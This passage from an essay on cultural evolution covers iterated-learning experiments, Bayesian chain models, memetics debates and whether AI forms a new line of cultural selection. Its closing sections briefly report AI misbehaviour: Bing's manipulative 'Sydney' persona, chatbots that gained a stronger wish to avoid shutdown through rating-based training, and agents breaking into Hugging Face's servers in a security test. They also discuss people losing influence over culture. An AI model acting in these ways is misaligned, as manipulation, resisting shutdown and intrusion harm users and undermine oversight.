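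Kirby and colleagues then ran four more chains with one change. If a student had used the same word for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures in the set the next student studied. The students didn't know this.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Different words at the start of each chain | 27 | 27 |
| Different words after ten students | 2, 4, 5 and 4 | 16, 12, 12 and 23 |
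| Average fall in error | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Now the words acquired parts. In one chain, the ninth student's words had one part for colour, one for shape and one for movement. The only exception was "renana", for a bouncing red circle.

The students already spoke at least one human language, so they may have applied its patterns to the alien one. Kirby and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because similar students produced a different kind of language in each experiment. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues also found language-like patterns when people in transmission chains memorised sequences without using them to name things or communicate.

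Both sides of the dispute can cite these results as support. Students rebuilt the missing half of the language by guessing, as Sperber would expect. But the second experiment also involved something close to selection, since words that stood for several pictures lost most of their chances of being passed to the next student.

### What a chain of learners converges on

Mathematical models can isolate what learners contribute. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains of learners who reason by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability she assigns to each possible language before hearing any speech. She updates these probabilities after she hears some.

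Suppose that a word could mean all dogs (A) or only terriers (B), and that every learner starts out 70% inclined towards A and 30% towards B. Each of them hears one remark, which points to the speaker's own meaning 90% of the time. After a remark that points to A, the probability of A is

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.955

and after a remark that points to B it is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.206

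Griffiths and Kalish first assume that a learner *samples* from her beliefs, so that if she thinks A is 95.5% likely she adopts it 95.5% of the time. A learner whose teacher means A will then adopt A with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206, or about 0.88. If her teacher means B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.28. Applying these two numbers again and again gives the chance that a later learner means A:

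| Learner in the chain | If the first speaker meant A | If the first speaker meant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 88% | 28% |
| 2nd | 81% | 45% |
| 5th | 72% | 65% |
| 10th | 70% | 70% |

Whatever the first speaker meant, the chance of A ends up at 70%, the same as the learners' prior. Individual learners still switch between meanings, but across many chains about seven in ten will hold A.

To see why it stops there, suppose that 70% of speakers mean A. Then 66% of remarks point to A and 34% to B. Learners adopt A after 95.5% of the first kind and 20.6% of the second, which comes to 70% again. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the shares settle at the prior for any number of languages and any amount of speech, as long as a chain of learners can get from any language to any other. The prior affects every learner directly, while the first speaker influences the tenth learner only through the nine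 learners in between.

The result seems to support Sperber, since the starting point disappears and only the shared bias remains, but it depends on how learners choose. If each learner adopts the likelier meaning, she will adopt whichever one the remark points to, because a 70% prior for A is too weak to outweigh the remark. In the long run half of the learners then hold A, and the prior has no effect on the outcome. If remarks are right only 60% of the time, the same rule makes everybody adopt A, whatever they hear.

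Smith (2009) showed in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* that the simple match between bias and outcome no longer holds when learners learn from several people instead of one. The proof of that match also assumes that learners know how the speech they hear came about, but the students in Kirby's second experiment did not know that anyone was removing ambiguous words.

A prior can be learned as well as innate. Griffiths and Kalish include anything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, such as limits on memory and what a person has learned elsewhere. English speakers' preference for "day-ta", for example, comes from English. Some of the biases that pull people's versions together may therefore come from culture, which fits Dennett's view of the mind fairly well.

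### Dennett's reply

Dennett agreed that learners correct what they hear, but he thought these corrections make copying more faithful. In his 2009 article on words as thinking tools, he pointed out that each language uses a small stock of speech sounds. A listener hears those sounds even in a hoarse voice or a foreign accent, and when she repeats the word she leaves out the hoarseness. Letters and musical notes work similarly. A typist who knows no Latin can copy a page of it exactly because she knows which marks count as the same letter.

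Claidière and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a student sees a lecturer misspell a word on the board but writes it correctly in her notes. They count this as rebuilding. Dennett would count it as copying to a norm, though he and they hardly disagree about what the student does.

Sperber's third condition can help here if we treat it as a matter of degree. Suppose the lecturer writes an unfamiliar place name of ten letters. The student's knowledge of the alphabet tells her that a badly drawn "a" is an "a", but there are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, and she has to get the right one from the board. With a laugh, almost all the information is already in the person before she hears anyone else laugh. In *What's in a meme?* (2017), Maarten Boudry regards Sperber's objection as the most important one against the replication model. He also distinguishes between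 information that people extract from a model and information that the model only evokes in them. *Replicate after reading* concludes that cultural replication remains a valid and useful idea even if one accepts Sperber's main points.

Correction preserves an item, even a word, only if the item already fits the norm. English speakers in the eighteenth century commonly turned "asparagus" into "sparrowgrass" because they corrected an odd word towards two familiar ones.

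Outside language, Dennett's reply works best where people recognise a limited set of correct forms, such as the notes in a tune, the digits in a sum or a reef knot. It works less well for the curve of a boat's hull or the thickness of a sauce, where a small difference can go unnoticed and the next person has no standard form to correct it to. Craftsmen can use moulds, templates and rulers as standards, but many traditions have managed without them.

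Beliefs are even harder to copy faithfully, because correcting errors in a text doesn't ensure that readers interpret it the same way. *Memetics Criticisms*, a web page that defends memetics, cites the Bible as a text that people transmitted fairly faithfully by detecting and correcting errors. That is a good example of what Dennett had in mind, but Christians who read nearly the same words have disagreed for centuries about what they mean.

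People also acquire many beliefs without imitating anyone. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that cultural transmission depends chiefly on processes such as argument, deliberate communication and trust, whose function may not be to reproduce ideas faithfully. For example, someone who hears a neighbour mention a crack in a bridge may conclude that the bridge is unsafe. She learned about the crack from him but did most of the reasoning herself, and he may not share her conclusion.

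### Whether differences last

The two accounts predict different outcomes when two groups start with different versions of an item. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two sets of chains, one for each version, so that the learners in both have the same biases on average. The versions should become more alike if people mostly rebuild the item, but the difference should last if they get most of the information from one another.

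Kirby and colleagues describe a similar experiment that Victoria Horner and colleagues ran in 2006 with chimpanzees and children. The researchers showed the first member of each chain one of two ways to open a puzzle box. In chains of up to ten, the last member still used the method the first had seen. A shared bias towards one method would have led all the chains to that method, so the result favours copying, although the learners had only two simple methods to choose from.

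The students who learned the alien languages seem to have rebuilt the categories but copied the words. All four chains in the first experiment eventually stopped distinguishing colours, which suggests that the students shared a tendency to treat shape and movement as more important. But in one chain "tuge" meant horizontal movement from the fourth student to the tenth, and no general bias explains why it should have that meaning.

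Real languages show the same division. "Dog" and "chien" have remained different for centuries, and a child adopted from France into an English-speaking family will say "dog", so the difference can't come from the children's own biases. But English and French speakers choose much the same shades as the best examples of red.

Differences between communities are often harder to interpret than this. Two fishing villages may keep using different hooks because they catch different fish, or because earlier learning gave their people different biases. The difference can last even if neither village copies very accurately.

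A short chain can also mislead. In the dogs and terriers example, the gap between the two sets of chains shrinks from 100 percentage points to less than one after ten learners. If each learner heard three remarks instead of one, the gap would still be about 30 points after ten learners, even though both sets would eventually converge on the same 70%. Experimenters would therefore do better to measure how fast a difference fades than to check whether any remains.

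## The case against explaining culture by selection

Sperber and the population modellers disagree about how people pass culture on, but both think an evolutionary theory of it is worth having. Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, describe opinion on this as sharply divided, with some critics denying that Darwinian models suit culture at all.

### People have reasons

Someone who builds a better kayak usually knows what was wrong with the old one. She changes the design to fix that problem rather than trying materials at random to see what floats. Her neighbours adopt her design because they can see that it works. If her reasons explain where the design came from and theirs explain why it spread, it is hard to see what selection adds to the explanation.

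Pinker has made a version of this objection, but "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), by Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, presents the sceptics' case most fully. Lewontin, the geneticist whose formulations of natural selection Godfrey-Smith compared, did not dispute Darwin's account of organisms. In 2005 he complained in The New York Review of Books that some academics were threatening Darwinism's status as a natural science by using it to explain the shape of ideas as well as the shape of brains.

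Darwin used selection sparingly when he wrote about culture, as Lewens points out in *Cultural selection* (2024). In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin described the survival of favoured words as natural selection. He also thought that selection among tribes had widened people's sympathies beyond their families. But he didn't use selection to explain how moral rules improved after that. He thought they improved through reasoning, with each step building on the one before. People could talk, they learned from experience what made others better off, and they reasoned that if they owed sympathy to strangers in their own nation, they owed it to foreigners too.

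Dennett answers that deliberate design is itself a kind of selection, but this does little to settle the objection. Lewens gives a more useful answer. If an inventor could produce a perfect steam engine at the first attempt, selection would not help explain its design. But no inventor can, and when a fairly good engine spreads, more people get the chance to tinker with it. The spread of one design therefore helps explain where the next one comes from, however intelligently people tinker.

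The philosopher John Wilkins adds, in *Darwinian evolution for culture* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), that intentions don't guarantee results. Lions intend to catch gazelles and gazelles intend to escape, but the outcome depends on how well each does. Engineers also have to test their ideas, most of which come from centuries of other people's trials. W. G. Runciman's *Culture does evolve*, a direct reply to Fracchia and Lewontin, defends heritable variation and competitive selection as the basis of both biological and cultural evolution. He sees no conflict between explaining one particular history and looking for general laws.

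These replies leave selection to explain part of culture, and a larger part where people can foresee less. Dennett's account should therefore be strongest for practices that work for reasons nobody knows.

### The two-day wait

Tukanoan people in northwest Amazonia follow one such practice when they make bread from bitter manioc, a root whose damaged cells release cyanide. They peel, wash and grate the roots, then rinse and squeeze the mash to separate the fibre from the starch and liquid. They boil the liquid at once to make a drink, but let the starch and fibre stand, ideally for 48 hours, before baking them.

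Bread baked after the full wait retains 3.2% of the poison-releasing chemicals in the raw roots, compared with 7.6% without any wait. Henrich argues that no cook could discover this for herself, because the earlier steps remove the bitterness and the illness caused by bread baked too soon takes a long time to appear. When the anthropologist Darna Dufour asked Tukanoan women why they grew such poisonous varieties, they said their mothers had done it that way.

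Lewens accepts that the technique built up over generations, but he sees a problem with the claim that it was so hard to understand. If nobody could tell that waiting did any good, it is unclear why the first woman who waited kept doing it, or why anyone copied her. Following one's mother explains how a custom lasts, but not how it started. He suggests that a taste for fermented food, which is widespread among people and some other animals, may have encouraged people to wait.

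The measurements make his question harder to avoid. Bread baked after 24 hours still contains 7.4% of the chemicals, so the first day of waiting removes almost nothing. A family that left its mash overnight would have been hardly any healthier than one that didn't. Selection for health therefore could not easily have lengthened the wait from nothing to a day, and something else probably did.

Once some families waited two days, selection could have favored the custom without anybody noticing. Their daughters would have been healthier, had more children and taught them the same recipe. The custom may have started because people liked the taste and lasted partly because it improved their health, though nobody recorded what happened.

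Even a daughter who follows her mother's recipe has to use some judgement about which of her mother's movements belong to it. Lewens compares her to someone who retells his mother's bedtime story. He may keep the three bears and the porridge but change the wording and leave out the hand gestures and the cup of tea his mother drank while she told it.

### Fitness after the fact

Calling a slogan a good replicator does not explain why it spread if the only evidence for the claim is that it spread. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), the psychologist Daniel Nettle remarks that after some forty years of discussion, the journals of sociology, politics and history are not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

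Biologists can answer this charge by measuring a feature first. They can time deer over a fixed distance, predict that the faster ones will escape more predators, and count the fawns later. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar when they measured each song's appeal separately from its success. So cultural fitness need not be an empty idea, but it may explain less than expected, as it did in their study. Researchers can also check their explanations against the neutral model.

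Before measuring fitness, one has to decide what to count, and researchers disagree about this. Lewens describes two definitions that sound alike:

- Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, two founders of the mathematical study of culture, counted how quickly people accept a trait.
- Jonathan Birch and Cecilia Heyes count how many learners a trait attracts to the person who has it.

As computers spread, everyone might independently work out the same obvious trick for pressing several keys at once. The trick would be very fit by the first definition but not by the second, since nobody would learn it from anyone else.

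More strangely, Richerson and Boyd's definition implies that kayaks could become superb through a series of better designs without any selection. Suppose learners give equal attention to people who use two methods of building kayaks, but find one easier to remember because it makes more sense. That method replaces the other, then a better one replaces it, and so on. Richerson and Boyd call this content bias and reserve "selection" for cases where a trait brings its holder more learners. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi would count the same history as selection.

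A related problem arises with the Price equation, which separates how many copies an item leaves from how closely those copies resemble it. Lewens thinks the two are often hard to tell apart in culture. In the "data" example, selection worked against "day-ta" only because every later use of the word counted as a descendant, whatever its pronunciation. If we count only uses that keep the same pronunciation, the two pronunciations do equally well and there is no selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, also applies the Price equation to the claim that selection explains design in culture as it does in organisms. He describes parts of the literature as gripped by an analogy.

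Lewens accepts several definitions as long as authors say which one they are using. But the claim that selection explains how kayaks improved can be true on one definition and false on another, and Dennett seldom says what he is counting. Henrich avoids the problem in *The Secret of Our Success*, his book on cultural evolution, where he never uses the term "cultural selection".

### When are two items the same meme?

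Counting copies also requires a rule for what counts as a copy. Dennett doesn't have one, according to Grabarczyk (2019), in *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?* He offers three pairs of words as a test:

| Pair | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Polish "idea" and English "idea" | Same spelling, slightly different sound | Same |
| Polish "aktualnie" and English "actually" | Similar | Different |
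| English "son" and the ancient Greek word for a son | Different sound, same distant root | Same |

Dennett writes that copies descended from one ancestor form a type, much like a species. That doesn't help here, because the words in each pair have a common ancestor, and he doesn't say how much they must change before they become different memes.

Grabarczyk also tells of some British friends who saw the word "kurczaki" ("chickens") on the window of a meat shop in Poland. They found the sound so funny that they began to call anything bizarre "kurczaki". They had copied a sound and given it a new meaning, and Dennett's account doesn't settle whether that made it a new meme.

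Dennett's other rule is that two items belong to the same meme if people find them similar enough. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf examines this rule in *Mental Evolution*. It works for spelling, because readers mostly agree about which word a misspelling is meant to be, but people agree much less about which jackets belong to the same fashion. Rathkopf argues that where such judgements vary a great deal, an item's features stop predicting its success and it spreads by drift. But drift can't explain good design, which is mainly what Dennett wanted memes to explain.

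The best reply is that a researcher needs only a way of identifying units for the question she is asking. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues counted "sneaked" and "snuck" as competing forms, and the two are easy to tell apart. Someone studying sounds can treat the two uses of "kurczaki" as one item, while someone compiling a dictionary can treat them as two. Biologists study natural selection even though they often disagree about where one species ends and another begins. This reply defends particular studies, but it gives up on dividing all of culture into units of one kind.

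### Copying a meaning

Grabarczyk's other objection is that Dennett leaves meaning unexplained, and no counting rule can answer it. Dennett says people pick up words without understanding them, but when he discusses how words spread, he usually means words together with their meanings, and a listener can't simply imitate meanings.

Grabarczyk contrasts memes with genes. Before anyone knew what genes were made of, biologists proposed them as the unseen cause of the resemblance between parents and offspring. "Meme" is a name for the words, tunes and customs that people repeat, so using it doesn't explain why people repeat them.

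He does think the idea suits internet jokes and political "dog whistles", coded messages that people often share without knowing what they mean. But he doubts that collecting memes could produce understanding. He prefers an explanation that begins with cooperation and, in his view, doesn't need memes. People who act together have to give one another reasons, and their community judges whether those reasons are good.

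Dennett admitted that he still needed to give an account of meaning. Researchers can track meanings without a finished theory of them, as Kirby, Cornish and Smith did when they recorded which moving shapes each student called "tuge". But their students already understood what words are for, so experiments like theirs can show how meanings change but not how sounds first came to have meaning.

### Concepts with a great deal of room

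Rathkopf likes much of Dennett's book but thinks its main concepts are too liberal. In *Mental Evolution*, he says that Dennett defines memes more loosely than anyone before him and lets nearly every interesting feature of natural selection vary. This sometimes makes it hard to say what the theory claims about the world.

He gives the example of someone who uses a phone app to identify a song playing nearby, then buys it online. Her copy comes from the studio recording, and the performance she overheard only prompted her to get it. By Sperber's standard, she hasn't copied that performance. Dennett still counts the episode as meme transmission because he considers the prompting "at least a bit of midwifery".

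If copying can include prompting, and selection can include an engineer's planning, few cultural changes could count against the theory. Dennett reasonably defends it as a point of view for comparing hypotheses, but then the explanations have to come from those hypotheses. Even so, Rathkopf is convinced that it is worth asking what makes an item spread, and he expects the answers to be most useful where people understand little and copy strictly.

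### Who is competing?

Dennett knows that memes have no minds. But his claims that they compete or exploit us can sound like complete explanations, even though they leave out what people noticed, remembered and chose to repeat, which is where a psychologist would want to start.

In an example Rathkopf discusses, news of one teenager's suicide appears to make other suicides in the same country more likely for weeks or months. The memetic suggestion is that the idea is well suited to reproducing in human brains. Rathkopf concedes that this explanation is thin. It doesn't show why the news affects only a few readers, or whether a different kind of report would do less harm.

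The worry dates back to Darwin's time. Darwin took the word "selection" from breeders, who really do choose. Alfred Russel Wallace, who also discovered natural selection, warned him about the word in July 1866, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Even Wilkins, who defends a Darwinian view of culture in Evolving Thoughts, warns that describing evolution in terms of intentions sounds helpful but ends up systematically misleading people.

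Darwin's metaphor did not mislead biologists because they could say the same things without it, and Dennett's defenders can often do so too. They can say that a chain letter's threat frightens some recipients, and asking how the threat affects the number of copies is a good way to find this out. If nobody can restate a claim without the metaphor, the metaphor was being used in place of an explanation that nobody had.

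### Why memetics faded

The *Journal of Memetics* closed in 2005, while research on cultural evolution kept growing. The lack of an agreed unit in memetics can't fully explain this difference, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few signs of consensus on what evolves in cultural evolution either.

Unlike the memeticists, the modellers had equations they could use to work out what to measure. They could also study learning without deciding whether culture contained replicators, or even whether selection was at work. In 1973, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed that learning within families could make relatives' IQ scores alike even without genetic differences. That result undermined careless claims about genes and intelligence, and it didn't depend on memes or cultural selection. Boyd and Richerson also trained students, including Henrich and McElreath, who went on to do their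 own experiments and fieldwork. Memeticists had an interesting vocabulary, but much of their work redescribed things people already knew.

*Biological and cultural evolution* (2007) opens with a list of 14 works, from 1870 to 2006, that draw on the parallel between biological and cultural evolution. None is by Dawkins, Dennett or Blackmore. One paper's list is slight evidence, but it suggests that later researchers had little need for their work.

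### Nobody in charge

Dennett could have given up the meme and kept most of his view. Rathkopf notes that Lewens's classification of theories would put Dennett among the selectionists if he didn't insist on the word "meme". The objections about identity and metaphor count against the meme as a unit of culture, but they give no reason to think anyone planned the English past tense. The objection about meaning damages Dennett's account of how people came to understand things, but a critic could accept it and still believe that no one designed the vocabulary.

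The charge of emptiness applies to Dennett's use of selection in place of a designer. A custom that nobody designed may still owe little to selection, because drift or a shared bias may have produced it. Each claim that selection shaped a custom therefore needs its own evidence, which Dennett rarely gives.

Only the objection from intention challenges the thesis that nobody needs to be in charge, and it succeeds wherever someone saw what was needed and made it. But people can have reasons for everything they do without anyone intending the result. If Lewens is right about the manioc bread, one woman left the mash standing because she liked the taste, and her daughter did it because her mother had, but neither was trying to remove the cyanide.

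## Two views of AI: a new line of selection, or a store of human culture

In every account described so far, people do the copying and choosing, even when they don't understand what they are passing on. AI systems can now write, reword and recommend texts with little human help, and researchers disagree about what this means for culture. Blackmore thinks machines are beginning to copy, vary and select information in a line of evolution separate from ours. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think AI is a new way for people to use what other people know, like print and libraries before it.

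### Selection outside human brains

In his 1989 lecture, Dennett pointed out that a New York pigeon meets about as many words, pictures and signs each day as a human New Yorker does, but these make no difference to the pigeon, which will take a crumb from under a tabloid as readily as from under The New York Times. He therefore thought memes still depended on human minds, but he allowed that "non-human meme-evaluators" might one day do the selecting.

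In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) built a theory on that exception. She describes the history of life as a series of new ways to copy. Genes built animals, and one kind of animal, our ancestors, began to imitate. What they imitated became a second replicator, which evolved in its own directions. People then built computers, which also copy information, and she thinks these have begun to produce a third replicator. She called the things it copies "temes", short for technological memes, but later renamed them "tremes" because "temes" confused people.

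In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, Blackmore uses "Pandorans" for any species that starts a second replicator. If the Pandorans survive the early dangers of their culture, the species and its culture may adapt to each other, as diseases and hosts sometimes do. Alternatively, copying, varying and selecting may begin outside the species, which she regards as a second point of danger.

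This condition is demanding because machines have to copy, vary and select information. A photocopier only copies, and a spam filter only selects. Blackmore's main example in 2010 was the search engine, which answers each request with a new combination of pages picked by a program. She conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting. When a reader said he enjoyed digging through Wikipedia, she replied that he was still the one who wanted and chose the information. The crucial step, in her view, would come when artificial systems did similar digging for their own purposes.

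Her argument doesn't need machines with desires, although the word "purposes" suggests them. She told another reader that self-awareness is irrelevant and that what matters is what gets copied. Suppose an AI agent works out how to fix a common software error and saves a note about it in a shared folder. Other agents find the note and save reworded versions, and a program deletes the versions that agents seldom open. If nobody reads the notes, copying, variation and selection all take place outside human brains, whether or not the agents understand anything. If an engineer regularly deletes the notes she thinks are bad, she does some of the selecting.

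Blackmore's evidence that an evolutionary process among machines is already independent of us is thin. In 2024 she pointed to the growth of AI and to systems that communicate without human intervention. But banks' computers have exchanged messages overnight for decades without developing traditions. She also holds that nobody can control a vast evolutionary process from the inside, and that people may end up supplying it with energy, as mitochondria do for our cells. An engineer can still switch off a single server. Blackmore could answer that no engineer can switch off the internet, so how much control people have depends on the system.

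She also expects digital technology to help evolution along because it copies so exactly. Computers do copy files exactly, but when a language model reads a note and writes its own version, it rebuilds the content partly from what it learned in training, as Sperber thinks people do. An idea can therefore be lost in a rewrite even if the file containing it was copied perfectly.

John Wilkins objected to a magazine version of Blackmore's argument in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009). His first papers were about memes, but he had lost faith in the idea. He recalls watching someone extract DNA for a school project. The smoky white goo in the test tube did not replicate. He argues that DNA needs a cell and the cell needs an environment, so the whole system reproduces, not the DNA alone.

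Wilkins therefore prefers the term *reproducer*, which he takes from the philosopher Jim Griesemer. A reproducer is a physical thing that gives rise to others like it, and it need not contain anything like a digital code. If machines or their products reproduce in this sense, Wilkins expects them to evolve. But every new species is a new kind of reproducer, so he sees no reason to single out machines or their products as the third great step in the history of life.

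This makes Blackmore's claim less important but doesn't show that it is false. (His complaint that culture contains hardly anything digital is also weaker for computer files than for hats and handshakes.) It is most useful as advice about where to look. A phrase that one language model favours can reach the next model through training only if text containing it circulates and a company collects that text and trains on it. People usually take part in this process, even if none of them notices the phrase.

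### People and machines as one unit

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a person and an AI system that exchange ideas and depend on each other could, over a long period, become a new unit of selection, meaning that selection would act on the two together. The paper starts from Dennett's picture of human minds full of words, concepts and norms that spread through communication. For most of history, it says, these could last only in human minds and institutions, which kept them roughly in line with what people could use. Language models can now recombine and reproduce them easily.

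They outline a mathematical model, though without data. Much of it resembles the formula for "Auld Lang Syne", with a term for mutation added. The more unusual part concerns memory. Let E stand for how strongly an item has impressed itself on people or on language models, x for its share of what is in circulation, and N for the rate at which new material appears. Then

dE/dt = α(Nx − E)

where α is the rate at which old impressions fade. Solé and colleagues assume that α is larger for people, who mostly remember recent things, than for language models, whose training text works more like an archive.

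Suppose a slogan drops out of use completely, so x is zero. E then shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt). If α is 1 per year for people and 0.1 for language models (both numbers are invented), then after five years people retain less than 1% of the impression and language models about 61%. In this model, strong impressions also lead to new variants, so language models would keep producing phrases that resemble the dead slogan, and some of these might catch on. One could check this by comparing how often people and language models use dated expressions. However, what a real language model has learned stays fixed until its developer trains it again, rather than fading smoothly.

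The equations track memes in a mixed population of people and models, so they contain no pairs. Pairs would be units of selection only if they differed from one another, passed their ways of working on to new pairs, and did so at rates that depended on those ways of working. For example, a lawyer and her AI assistant might develop a good method of drafting contracts, which her firm then gives to every new lawyer as a file of instructions. But one could equally well say that the firm copied the file. Solé and colleagues present pairs as a possible unit of selection, and recognise that a stable higher-level unit would need something to align the partners' interests and suppress conflict between them.

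### When culture stops answering to people

Other researchers worry more about whom cultural evolution serves than about what its unit is. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) defines the term as a process in which AI agents gradually displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture. By the end of this process, culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to people's preferences, and people can no longer recognise the change. The paper builds on Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture.

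Sahoo describes three kinds of displacement:

- in production, when machine-made stories, music and images win attention because they are cheap and personal
- in selection, when programs decide which ideas reach people
- in participation, when people work out their values in conversation with AI companions, tutors and therapists instead of with one another

The strongest part of the argument concerns a weak safeguard that human culture has always had: items that ruin their hosts tend to disappear along with the communities that keep them going. A diet that kills its followers, for example, loses the people who would have recommended it. But if programs write and recommend the articles about the diet, they can keep promoting it whatever happens to its followers. In Dennett's terms, the diet is then like a parasite that can breed outside its host, so harming the host does less to limit its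 spread.

Sahoo's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Nobody had programmed it. Accounts of it spread through the news and social media, where later models could pick them up in training, and researchers found that models from other companies would readily behave like Sydney when prompted. Sahoo concludes that the training loop, rather than people, spread this cultural strain. That conclusion goes too far, because people also helped spread Sydney and did much of the selecting. Users deliberately coaxed it out, and journalists wrote about it because readers found it fascinating.

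The definition also makes capture hard to detect. If people can't recognise it, a public that seems content might still be captured. Sahoo proposes an index that averages four measurable things: how much popular culture people make, how much of it people select, how much they interact with other people, and how diverse the machines' output is. But someone who enjoys machine-written thrillers lowers the index while getting what she wants. Sahoo can reply that AI may have shaped what she wants, but on Dennett's account culture has always shaped everyone's wants. A better sign of trouble would be a lasting gap between what people click on and what they would choose on reflection.

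### Machine culture, one process at a time

Machines may have taken over much of one process and little of another, though Blackmore's condition invites a yes or no answer. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) examines variation, transmission and selection separately. It defines machine culture as culture that machines either produce or help to pass on, so most of it can still involve people.

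| Process | What machines can do | What people still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Combine "armchair" and "avocado" in a picture, or find unusual moves in the board game Go | Prompts, rules, and most of the works that the programs learned from |
| Transmission | Explain, summarise or translate what others have written | Questions, and decisions about what to believe and repeat |
| Selection | Rank posts, suggest books, and recommend people to follow | Clicks, purchases, ratings, and the choice of which program to use |

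Go provides the clearest case of machine variation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in four games out of five. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing its move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. It had first learned from a large collection of human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people had developed over centuries, and found better ones.

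No person judged the individual moves in that training, because the rules of Go determine who has won. So machines can generate and select good new candidates without human judgement. But AlphaGo Zero is more like one very fast learner than a culture. Blackmore's condition requires items to spread from one machine to others, and AlphaGo Zero's moves didn't spread until people began to study its games.

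Brinkmann and colleagues expect machines to both preserve and lose culture as they transmit it. A chatbot can teach a language with few living speakers better than a dictionary can. But language models handle a language poorly when they were trained on little text in it. If speakers of a small language let a model polish their writing, they could lose some of the features that make the language distinctive.

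Selection runs in both directions between people and machines. A bookseller's program may match two customers who bought the same film and album, then suggest to one a novel that the other liked. The second customer has in effect recommended the novel to a stranger. People also select what machines do, for example by rating a model's answers during training. Brinkmann and colleagues report that training on such ratings has made some chatbots express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down, which their developers did not intend.

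Training a model on human ratings is close to Darwin's unconscious selection, since the raters pick answers they like and so change the model in ways nobody planned. It is hard to say whether machines or people do the selecting, because the ratings come from people and the training program generalises from them.

The framework doesn't settle whether machines will form a separate line of evolution, and its authors call many of their predictions tentative. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) goes a little further, treating language models both as products of cultural evolution and as new agents in it. It suggests that the models may come to mediate creation, transmission and selection together as people grow more dependent on them.

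### A technology for using what other people know

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), political scientist Farrell, developmental psychologist Gopnik, statistician Shalizi and sociologist Evans argue that large models store and pass on what people know, as writing, print and internet search do. They distinguish these technologies from ones that merely affect culture, such as steam engines, and reject the idea that language models are agents in the making.

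They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce more information than anyone could handle to a simple summary. A baker who knows the price of flour can plan her week without knowing about every harvest and shipping delay behind it. These summaries are *lossy*, meaning they leave out details that nobody can recover from them. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. A language model similarly summarises an enormous amount of writing, and people can use it to turn a plain argument into flowery prose or the reverse.

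On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers, though it feels like a conversation with one helpful individual. Farrell and colleagues think that people have always passed on information through invented characters such as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and that chatbots are successors to these characters.

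They argued against treating models as agents by pointing to how people create the ideas that they later pass on. People perceive a changing world, form ideas about how it works, revise those ideas as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. Large models, they wrote, only sample and generate text and images, and have no conception of truth and falsity. They thought more data and computing power alone would not change this, though they saw no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't have these abilities. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

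The word "cultural" in this argument goes back to work by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, who also tested whether models could innovate. They asked children, adults and several language models to solve problems without the usual tool. For example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but the round base of the teapot would work. Children and adults mostly saw this. The models were good at identifying which objects belong together but worse than people at choosing a usable substitute.

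The result is consistent with a system that has learned which things people mention together. But it comes from models from 2023, and the newer ones did much better than the older ones, so we can't infer from it how later models would do on the same puzzles. The models also had no chance to try something, see it fail and try again.

### Storybooks that act

AI agents do get that chance, and they do things that a library catalogue does not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

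In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay for The Economist, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) updated the argument to cover such cases, drawing on two books. In 1959 the historian Jacques Barzun distinguished intelligence, which is alive and changes, from intellect, which is the knowledge that people have fixed in writing. Intellect lets a mathematician combine insights from distant fields without discovering them all herself. A year later Albert Lord described the epic singers of Yugoslavia, who couldn't read but could perform for hours. They put their songs together afresh at each performance from a stock of characters, phrases and episodes, rather than memorising them line by line.

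Shalizi and Farrell think a language model does to Barzun's intellect what those singers did to stories. Training compresses mathematics, computer code, history and fiction into statistical patterns, from which the model can improvise. An agent can also submit a proof to Lean, a computer language that checks each step, and try again if Lean rejects it. Shalizi and Farrell quote the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who describes such agents as "wrappers" around accumulated mathematical knowledge. They also note that people were already working towards a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem when the agents found one first.

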